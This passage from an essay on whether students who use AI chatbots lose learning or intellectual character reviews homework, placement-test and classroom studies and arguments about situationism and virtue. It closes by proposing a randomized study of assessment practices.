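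Software could do some of the guiding, and Pritchard allows that a device can help someone acquire a virtue. Voinea and colleagues suggest study modes that give hints and hold back the full answer. Naeem (2025), in *Teaching Skills and Intellectual Virtues with Generative AI*, proposes an AI tutor that teaches students to ask good questions. But Ruth can close the tutor and open an ordinary chatbot, and she has a reason to as long as she only wants the mark. *The AI-extended student mind* (2026) recommends gamification, the use of features borrowed from games, to get first-year students to welcome difficulty. If that involves points, Nguyen would probably ask whether the students will end up wanting the difficulty or the points.

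The rest of the guidance would have to come from the institution. Voinea and colleagues describe two ways for a teacher to set the same 1,500-word essay. In one, the teacher gives no advice about AI, marks structure and fluency, and never mentions the essay again. In the other, students explain in a short plan how AI influenced their approach, write the key sections in their own words, check at least one of the AI's claims, and discuss the essay after handing it in. The teacher gives marks for their reasoning.

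An institution that rewards outputs has little reason to prefer the second way, and Ruth gets no marks for the extra work needed to meet Pritchard's conditions. A chatbot can also write the plan and the record of checking, so only the discussion would make much difference, and it takes up teachers' time. Voinea and colleagues expect schools with more money and better-trained staff to teach students to question AI, and poorer schools to use it mainly for efficiency, much as calculators in poorly resourced schools risked becoming mere shortcuts.

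*The AI Era Could Be Character Education's Defining Moment*, from the Jubilee Centre, a British research centre for character education, is more hopeful. It holds that AI has made it respectable for schools and universities to care about how students work as well as what they produce. Some universities may well change in this way now that they can't trust the essay. Aylsworth and Castro make their argument conditional on such changes. They think students' moral reasons to write their own papers depend on teachers being able to make the assignments worthwhile, which takes institutional support. If Ruth's marker only has time to write 65 at the bottom of her essay, Ruth has a weaker reason to do the work herself.

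## Whether learners who use AI end up knowing less

How much Ruth loses by not writing her own essay depends partly on what she would have learned from writing it. The corruption argument, the incentive defence and the extended-mind view all make assumptions about this, but it is a factual question. Studies in places as different as Chinese schools and American universities seem at first to conflict. In some, AI users do much worse once they have to work without AI, and in others they do better.

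### Pupils who finish their homework early

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study, covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary pupils in a central Chinese county of more than a million people. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of homework marks, homework times and monthly closed-book exam results. In June 2025 teachers sent the pupils a survey asking whether they used AI and when they had started. By then about 80% used it, up from almost none in 2022, and most relied on general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

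A simple comparison of users with non-users could mislead, because the two groups may have differed all along. Strömberg and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-differences. For pupils who started using AI in a given month, they worked out how much marks had changed since the month before. They then subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never used AI:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

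In an invented example, the users' average exam mark falls from 100 to 79 while the non-users' falls from 100 to 99, perhaps because the exams got harder. The estimated effect of AI is then −21 − (−1) = −20. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and anything that affected both groups equally. It works only if the users' marks would have changed in the same way as the non-users' without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe that directly, but before the users started using AI, the two groups' marks were almost identical and rose and fell together.

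About six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher than they otherwise would have been, and their average homework time had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their monthly exam marks were 20% lower. Scores on the major entrance exams, which cover several years of work, fell more gradually. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the senior high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

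Most of the loss fell on pupils who seemed to be outsourcing their homework to AI. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, less time than even the fastest non-users took. Their homework marks were about what a chatbot would get by itself, and their exam marks were very low. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes had exam marks similar to those of non-users who took as long. The loss also grew with use, from 5% among pupils who reported up to an hour a week to 30% among those who reported five hours or more. Strömberg and colleagues did not see what the pupils asked the chatbots, so they inferred outsourcing from the times and marks.

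The losses are large enough to call for some caution. In maths the drop was 0.84 standard deviations, whereas *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* cites a review of 747 trials of educational programmes in which the median effect was 0.10. Yet the AI users cut their total weekly study time by only 5 or 6%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other work too, and then get less out of lessons because they are out of practice.

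Something other than AI might have caused the fall in exam marks. Most pupils used AI through an app, so some may have started when they first got a phone, which brings other distractions. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI saw their marks fall by more than 20% in six months. That makes illness or trouble at home an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change that mostly affected new AI users, such as getting a phone. The rise in homework marks as exam marks fell is better evidence against distraction, since a distracted pupil would probably do worse at both.

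### The same problems with and without a supervisor

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an American online maths platform, to compare two kinds of problem, without asking students about AI. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem is harder to hand over because she has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were just getting quicker, or ALEKS had become easier to use, their times should have fallen on both kinds of problem.

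After ChatGPT's release, university students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 27% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no clear change among fifth graders, who are about ten and do less work unsupervised.

Students who spend less time on word problems aren't necessarily learning less, since they may have become better at solving them. One way to check is to compare supervised and unsupervised tests. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in maths courses, and some students take it under supervision while others take it at home. In the unsupervised tests, time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems. In the supervised tests it didn't change, although any real gain in speed should have shown up there too.

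Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether the answers were right. Students usually take the placement test once, practise on the platform and then take it again. ALEKS chooses most of the questions to suit the student, which would distort a comparison, so the researchers used only the one question in thirty that it assigns at random. On the supervised retakes, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% over the eleven quarters, relative to graph problems. For a student with a 60% chance of a right answer, that would mean a drop to 53%. On the unsupervised retakes the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same student from 60% to 74%. A college that looked only at unsupervised tests would have thought its students were improving.

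The estimate for supervised students rests on only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. The study times and test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who outsourced their practice were the ones who answered wrongly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although the result is unlikely to help sell it.

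AI is almost certainly why results rose at home, but the fall under supervision could have another cause, though Rismanchian and colleagues think no other explanation fits both. If each year's new students read a little less well than the last, they would do worse on word problems under supervision, and a chatbot would hide this at home. The supervised fall alone doesn't show whether students lost knowledge by using AI or arrived with less.

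### When chance decides who gets AI

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers assign AI at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave GPT-4 to some of about 1,000 Turkish high-school students during maths practice. One version, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another, GPT Tutor, gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. Practice marks were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When all the students then worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had it. The GPT Tutor group mostly avoided this loss but didn't do clearly better than the students who had never had AI.

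According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the chat logs showed that most GPT Base users simply asked for the answer. GPT-4 gave the right one only 51% of the time, so students may have been copying mistakes as well as missing practice. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should remove part of the harm, but probably not most of it. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which Chinese chatbots got around 90% of ordinary school questions right, yet pupils who seemed to copy from such chatbots did badly in exams.

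The most encouraging result for ordinary chatbots comes from Middlebury College in the United States. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. The researchers let half of them use AI, and about 70% of those did. All the students then took a short test, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, all without AI. Nobody had told them about the second session in advance.

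The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56%, and 3.9 points higher a week later, where the others averaged 50%. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the second would still turn up about one time in fifteen. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group, and leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the first gap. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. The AI group's second essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

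The gains seem to have depended on how students used the chatbot. The researchers read the conversations and found that 61% of users had only worked with AI, for example by asking it to explain a concept, while 9% had only had it do the work and 27% had done both. Students who only had it do the work handed in first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, their essays were slightly worse than those of students without AI. This fits the idea that outsourcing produces a good essay but little learning, but this group was only about six people, and they had chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot.

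### Hints instead of answers

If asking AI for answers leaves pupils knowing less, a school could try to stop them from asking. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks leading questions, in about half their maths lessons. The teacher introduced each topic, pupils worked on it in pairs sharing a device, and the class then discussed it.

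These pupils improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than those in ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Only 5% of conversations focused on getting a direct answer, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, records that 1,637 pupils took the final test and that whether pupils dropped out was unrelated to their group.

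Google helped to run this trial of its own product, though an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, designed and gave the tests. The margin of error is also wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. A bigger limitation is that the comparison classes didn't get the same lesson plan without Gemini. Working in pairs and discussing the results might have helped even if pupils had used a good worksheet instead of the chatbot. The trial shows that a teacher can build a useful lesson around AI, but it is weaker evidence about pupils who use AI alone on their phones.

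Students can also get around a chatbot that gives hints. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied 153 students on a course in mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. The students had two tools, both running on older OpenAI models. One commented on proofs they had already written, and the other was a chatbot instructed to avoid giving complete solutions. In one exchange, a student answered the chatbot's questions with "I don't know, tell me", and then "Tell me the answer", and got a more explicit step each time.

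Students were randomly assigned to get the tools after either the first or the second midterm exam. Between the exams, those with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, taken without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjusting for their earlier marks, but the margin of error ran from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so there may have been no difference. The later group could also use other chatbots for homework, which would make an effect in either direction harder to detect.

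Once everyone had the tools, each extra 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the third midterm. Use of the tool that commented on students' own proofs showed no such link. Chen and colleagues seem too quick to recommend against open-ended chatbots as tutors on this evidence. Less confident students used the chatbot much more, and although the analysis adjusted for confidence and earlier marks, students who were struggling in other ways may also have asked for more help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the two tools had different effects.

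### Why the results differ

| Setting | Who decided how to use AI | Period of use | Later results without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese secondary schools | Pupils | Up to 30 months | 20% lower after six months |
| ALEKS maths platform | Students | Eleven quarters | Odds of a right answer 25% lower |
| Turkish schools, ordinary chatbot | Pupils | Practice sessions | 17% lower |
| Turkish schools, chatbot with hints | Pupils, within its limits | Practice sessions | Close to pupils without AI |
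| Carnegie Mellon proof course | Students | Between two midterms | No significant difference |
| Middlebury College | Students | 35 minutes | 3.9 points higher a week later |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers | Eight weeks | 0.26 standard deviations higher |

Learners mostly did worse when they could use AI as they liked, and did best when a teacher planned its use. The exception is Middlebury, where students could have asked for a finished essay but few simply did that, probably because they had nothing to gain by finishing early. They had to stay in the room for at least 50 minutes, and they were competing for cash prizes, with each right answer on the tests improving their chances. The researchers say they measured how much students learn in a fixed amount of time, and that AI could still lower learning overall if students use it to save time.

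Time spent on the work could explain much of the difference between the Middlebury and Chinese results. Students who spend as long on the work as they would have without AI seem to learn about as much, or a little more, and most of the Chinese pupils spent less time. The comparison among the Chinese pupils is only suggestive, because it groups them by what they did after they started using AI, and those who kept working as long may have had stricter parents.

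Trials that give everyone the same tool and steer some learners towards doing their own thinking are better evidence that the manner of use matters. The Middlebury researchers found six. In four, including the Turkish one, the steered learners later did better than the others by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a programming tutor that gave hints worked no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

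Whether the assisted work earns marks probably also matters. The Chinese pupils had weekly homework that teachers graded, and the Carnegie Mellon students had ordinary coursework, so both groups had a reason to get right answers quickly. In Sierra Leone, pupils were doing an exercise in class with the teacher in the room. But none of these studies compared marked with unmarked work, and the settings differ in too many other ways to know how much of the gap is due to marks.

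Short studies may miss some of the harm. The Chinese losses were small in the first month and reached their full size after about six months in ordinary exams and two years in the entrance exams. In Turkey the loss appeared within a single session, which Strömberg and colleagues attribute to the researchers loading the homework questions into the chatbot beforehand. The Chinese pupils had to work out for themselves how to get good answers from a general tool. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* provides some evidence against this explanation. It pooled studies of university students and found no significant difference in effects by length of study, method of measurement or version of the model. But a pooled analysis can compare only the lengths that researchers have tried, and few have followed students for two years.

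The method of testing matters most when some tests allow AI and others don't. Homework or practice marks rose in China, in Turkey and at Carnegie Mellon, so judging learning by those marks would have suggested that AI was working well in all three. Tests without AI also differ. The first Middlebury test had five multiple-choice questions on something the students had just read about. On the Chinese entrance exams, a pupil might have to combine algebra and geometry she had learned years apart and choose the method herself. A clear explanation from a chatbot could plausibly help a lot with the first kind of test and very little with the second.

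### What the three views can take from this

There is support for two steps of the corruption argument, that many students outsource work when they can and that those who do seem to learn less. Richardson's objection that the old assignments weren't teaching much looks weaker for schools, since pupils who skipped their homework evidently missed some learning, though university essays may be different. The biggest Chinese losses, averaging 27%, were in subjects such as politics and geography, which are closer to Ruth's history than maths is.

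But knowing less is not a vice. These studies are evidence of the bad effects that could make a habit of outsourcing an effects-vice, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the students have formed that habit. The Chinese pupils who kept using AI for two years may have formed a lasting habit, or they may have kept responding to homework that rewarded the same thing every week. The Middlebury students also enjoyed the task about 11% more when they could use AI, although that figure is uncertain and comes from one session. A critic would not expect this if AI itself made learning dull.

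The incentive defence fits the evidence from Middlebury, where students with spare time and a reward for knowing things mostly used a chatbot to learn. It fits the evidence from China less well. Wonkhe's students said that an approaching exam made them use AI to understand the material, but the Chinese pupils had closed-book exams every month and still outsourced their homework. Because the college entrance exam alone decides who gets into college, they had as strong an incentive to learn as any school could provide, and they hurt their own chances by outsourcing the work.

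A defender could answer that the pupils didn't know this. Their homework marks were going up, their exam marks fell gradually, and each teacher saw only one subject, where a drop of that size is not so rare. Strömberg and colleagues note that the Turkish students who did worse after using AI didn't think they had learned less. At Middlebury, students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual gain. So outsourcing could be a sensible choice for someone who is badly mistaken about how much it harms their learning. This defence is weaker than saying the students judged their situation correctly, but it suggests that schools could easily try telling students about the harm. There is some sign that people adjust, since the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in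 June 2025.

A believer in extended minds can object that almost every test here took the tool away, which is like testing Otto without his notebook. But the calculator studies also tested pupils without their calculators, and those pupils hadn't lost anything. The Chinese pupils' homework also measured how they did with AI. Those who finished fastest got about the marks the chatbot would have earned without them, so it is hard to see what they contributed, and Pritchard would presumably give them little credit for the result.

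Pupils who took their time are a better case for this view. They got higher homework marks than non-users and did about as well in exams, so using AI doesn't seem to have reduced what they could do alone. At Middlebury the gains lasted after the chatbot was gone, so it looks more like ordinary scaffolding than a permanent part of the student's mind. That still supports the claim that a chatbot can be good for a learner. If Ruth spent her week questioning one about Peel and arguing with its answers, nothing in these studies suggests she would know less history afterwards.

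## Whether the harm is to character or only to behaviour

A pupil who copied her homework from a chatbot for two years could probably make up what she missed with a few months of hard work. Catching up would not be enough if the copying had also left her unwilling to face hard questions or uninterested in the answers. The corruption argument depends on this further harm to character. Some philosophers doubt that most people have the kind of character an education could harm in this way.

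### The doubt about character

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris drew on social psychology to argue that most people don't have virtues or vices as philosophers usually understand them. He held that people's behaviour depends mostly on their circumstances, a view called situationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), Doris expects people with a full character trait to show it repeatedly in the same kind of situation (stability) and across very different situations (consistency). A student with the full trait of honesty would be honest in every exam and also with her landlord. Doris accepts that people have stable "local" traits, such as honesty in exams, but denies that most people are consistent, because trivial changes in their surroundings alter their behaviour too much.

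In one experiment he relies on, people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Another favourite example is a 1972 study in which 88% of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped to pick up dropped papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. That study had replication problems, and FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt to repeat a follow-up. In that attempt, people who found a dime were no more likely than others to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost.

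Mark Alfano extended the challenge to thinking. *Expanding The Situationist Challenge To Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012) sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- Many people know quite a bit.
- Knowledge is true belief that people acquire and keep by exercising intellectual virtues.
- Most people don't have the intellectual virtues that responsibilists describe.

As evidence for the last claim, Alfano cites a puzzle in which people must fix a candle to a corkboard so that it won't drip. Matthews explains that people solved it more often after watching a comedy or receiving sweets. Creativity that depends on such things doesn't look like a settled trait. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Situationism*, most contributors to an anthology on the subject accept that people think better in some situations than in others, but disagree about what follows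 from this.

Kidd and Battaly can escape Alfano's puzzle fairly easily, since their accounts of vice don't require them to define knowledge in terms of virtue. Doris's original claim is more awkward for them, because if most people don't have vices, schools can't be giving vices to very many people.

### An experiment that has held up

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are a better test of whether people think for themselves. A participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants went along with the obvious mistake on 36.8% of those rounds.

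The result has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%. They repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and got 33%. Paying for correct answers lowered the rate to 25% but did not remove the pressure. Earlier studies of payment had mixed results, and in one, payment increased conformity when the task was hard. Franzen and Mader also measured participants' intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and main personality traits, and found a convincing link with resisting the group only for openness.

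This seems to support situationism, since the company people were in affected their answers and most of their measured traits didn't predict much. But even under pressure, participants were right about two times in three. They also had to answer aloud, so some who answered wrongly probably knew the right answer and didn't want to look odd, which would be a failure of nerve or candour more than of judgement.

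It also suggests an explanation for outsourcing that involves neither marks nor vice. Half the students in Dartmouth's survey believed their peers were pasting in AI text. Ruth might do the same because she thinks everyone else does, and stop if she moved to a course where nobody did.

### Mixed characters

Defenders of character often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Aristotle thought that most people behave well out of fear of punishment. Others question the experiments. When researchers watched 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, though an average of 16 people were present. These replies defend the idea of virtue, but critics who say education harms character must also assume that ordinary students have characters that can get worse.

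The philosopher Christian Miller (2023) argues that Aristotelians should stop sorting people into the virtuous, the strong-willed, the weak-willed and the vicious, because fifty years of psychology suggest that character is more complex. He thinks most people have "mixed" traits, which operate across many situations but are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character and Moral Psychology* notes that this puts him at odds with both the Aristotelians and Doris. He agrees with Doris that virtue and vice are uncommon, but disagrees with him about whether people have consistent traits.

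Matthews illustrates the idea with cheating. One student might cheat even when she will probably be caught, and another only when it is safe. Neither is honest or thoroughly dishonest, but anyone who watched them for long enough could predict what each would do. Behaviour that looks inconsistent from outside may also make sense to the person. If Ruth regards essays as paperwork and podcasts as pleasure, it is consistent for her to skimp on the essay and listen closely to a podcast about Peel.

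Miller's view creates a difficulty for Kidd as well as for Doris. If most people's traits are mixed and stay mixed, a university could make its students much lazier without giving many of them a vice. Kidd and colleagues, who cite Miller, can reply that mixed traits needn't stay mixed, since they think malleable dispositions can harden into vices. Matthews describes how this might happen with open-mindedness. A student is at first willing to change her mind in only a few settings. This willingness spreads to other settings if her environment is friendly, but if it is hostile, the willingness fades or a habit of dismissing other views replaces it.

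Matthews even counts many of the situationists' experiments as examples of corrupting conditions, since they describe surroundings that bring out the worst in people. That is true, but the two views differ on what happens when people leave those surroundings. A situationist expects them to behave differently, whereas on Kidd's view some of the bad behaviour should persist if they stayed long enough.

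### Giving up when the chatbot goes

The experiments that come closest to testing for a vice are reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers recruited 1,222 people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed results from 1,058. They randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot, GPT-5, on a series of fractions or reading comprehension problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

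Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on how many they solved, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Task | People analysed | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
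| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

In the first experiment, the difference is about one extra skipped problem for every four people. But that experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with a chatbot could easily solve three without knowing any maths. The comparison group lost 43 of its 163 members, mostly or entirely to such checks, while the AI group lost 6 of 191. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

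The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in skipping shrank to three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The AI group still solved fewer of the last three problems, 71% against 77%. The reading experiment found a clear difference in skipping, but it was the smallest of the three. So the evidence that AI made people less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it made them give up sooner, which is real but uneven.

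How people used the chatbot seems to matter again. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they skipped 13% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%, a smaller share than people who never had AI did. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted quick answers may have been more eager to finish.

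Skipping a problem because it is difficult looks like a small case of what Locke called despondency. But fifteen minutes is too short a time to acquire a vice, or at least to tell that one has been acquired. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and did not follow them up, so the effect might have worn off within hours. They acknowledge this and call for experiments over many sessions.

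Other explanations don't involve character. People without a chatbot had just worked through a set of similar problems, so they were better practised and had more reason to think they could solve the next one. Liu and colleagues describe skipping as independent of ability. That seems too strong, because even a guess with no penalty takes some effort, and people try less when they expect to fail.

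Liu and colleagues suggest another mechanism. After a chatbot has solved several problems in seconds, people expect problems to take seconds, and working one out by hand feels slow. Similarly, someone who steps out of a taxi may find the last half-mile tedious without having become lazy. If the feeling wears off within the hour, it does little harm. But Liu and colleagues think it could build up, because each problem handed to the chatbot makes the next one feel more laborious to do alone. Enough short episodes could then leave a student stuck, much like Ruth after her busy week.

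### What students say about their habits

Researchers have so far studied lasting habits mostly by asking students. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. They wanted to know whether routine use of AI, as opposed to using it to get past one hard problem, goes with a general unwillingness to think.

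Students rated how far they agreed with statements about reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), the need for understanding (wanting to know why something is so) and critical thinking in their coursework. Students who trusted AI more used it more. Each extra standard deviation of use was associated with scores 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need for understanding.

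Of these, the need for understanding is closest to what Battaly's insensible person lacks, and it had the weakest link with AI use. The pattern was much the same for students early and late in their degrees, and for those with more and less experience of AI, so it doesn't seem to fade with study or experience. Students who liked technology, felt confident with computers and were comfortable with risk used AI more and, through that use, reported thinking less.

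Some of the printed figures need checking. The paper estimates the relationship between trust and reflection, through AI use, at −0.39, which lies outside the margin of error it gives, −0.54 to −0.45. The margin of error for the need for understanding is missing its minus signs. These may be slips in preparing the tables, but they make it hard to know how precise the results are.

A bigger problem is that Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed students only once. They assumed that trust leads to use and use leads to weaker habits, and their statistical method estimated how strong those links would be, but it can't show which way the influence runs. A student who never cared why an answer was right would find a chatbot attractive, and a student with too many deadlines might both use AI and reflect less. Heavy users who have heard that AI makes people stop thinking could also rate themselves lower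 out of guilt. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes.

The questions were also about coursework, so a student who had stopped reflecting altogether would give the same answers as one who had stopped only for her assignments. An advocate of the incentive defence could accept every number in the survey. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that handing work to AI may be a rational response to courses that reward efficiency and make shallow work easy.

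Reading the two studies together, with the experiments showing the cause and the survey showing the lasting habit, assumes that brief lapses build up into habits, which is the claim in dispute. The wider literature adds little. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, reviewed 70 studies of chatbots in education. They report signs of over-reliance and weaker independent learning, but call the evidence on the risks fragmented.

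### What would separate the views

Changing the rewards is one way to tell whether Ruth's character has changed or she is only responding sensibly to them. For instance, a tutor could start questioning her about her essays and see whether she goes back to doing the work. Even if she were slow to do so, that wouldn't prove corruption, because she might only be out of practice.

Unmarked work is even better evidence. The corruption argument gives reason to expect that students from a course that rewards finished essays will be less curious about things that aren't marked, and the incentive defence does not. How far this loss of curiosity spreads would show what kind of trait it is. A student who had lost interest only in academic history would have a local trait of the sort Doris allows. One who had also stopped asking questions about the news, or about a friend's illness, would be much closer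 to having a vice in the traditional sense.

Finally, similar students should become less alike if they attend institutions that reward different things. Comparing universities wouldn't be enough to test this, because students who enjoy arguing may choose one with oral exams. Researchers would need to know what the students were like when they arrived, and preferably assign them to universities at random.

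To satisfy believers in the extended mind, researchers should include a chatbot in some of the unmarked tasks and check whether students question its answers or just copy them.

### A study that could show it

A university that planned to add a conversation with a tutor to every essay could draw lots to decide which seminar groups started first. Half the groups would have the conversations from their first term. The others would submit essays as students do now and start the conversations in their third year. All the groups would get the same questions, reading and access to AI. Nobody would be worse off than today's students, and the late groups would spend two years in the conditions that critics call corrupting before moving out of them.

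Every student would take the same unmarked tasks on arrival, at the end of each year and a year after graduating. In one, she might get a flat fee to spend up to an hour on an unfamiliar question, with a folder in which two experts disagree. She could leave whenever she liked. The researchers would record whether she read both experts, whether she tried to find out why they differed, and when she gave up. Another task would come from outside her subject. Students would do each task on several days, so that a recent session with a chatbot or a bad night's sleep didn't decide the result.

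Suppose the tasks produce a score for inquiry out of 100, and the early groups stay at 60 throughout. The late groups' scores could then follow any of these invented patterns:

| Late groups | On arrival | End of second year | End of third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their marked work changes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Habits change, then recover | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Habits change and stay changed | 60 | 50 | 50 |

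The top row would support the incentive defence, and the bottom row would be the best evidence yet for corruption. The middle row would be harder to classify, because Kidd doesn't say how long a disposition must last to count as a vice. A habit that disappears within a year of the rewards changing seems closer to what a situationist would expect. To separate lost interest from lost skill, the researchers could give a random half of the late groups a refresher course in reading and writing unaided at the start of their third year.

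The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 students on each side. Students in the same seminar tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. With seminars of 20, and 5% of the variation lying between seminars, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to 780. If a third of the students drop out, the study would need to start with about 1,170 on each side, or 2,340 in all. Even then, the averages could miss the one student in a hundred Matthews worries about, whose curiosity never comes back. The researchers should therefore report how many students fell a long way as well as how far the typical student fell.

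This design would test the effect of rewarding essays, but not whether AI makes that effect worse. To test that, some of the groups on each side would have to write their essays on computers that block chatbots. Researchers could then check whether blocking AI made more difference to the students whose marks depended only on the essay. The test would be imperfect, because students could still use their phones at home, and nearly all of them would have arrived after years of using AI. Any effect of that use on their habits would already be included in their starting scores.

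A cheaper version is possible wherever universities are already changing how they assess students. Researchers could give the same unmarked tasks, before and after the change, to students at a university that is about to switch and at one that isn't, and compare how their scores move, as the Chinese study did with exam marks. They would have to start before the new rules take effect, because they couldn't measure the students' earlier curiosity afterwards.
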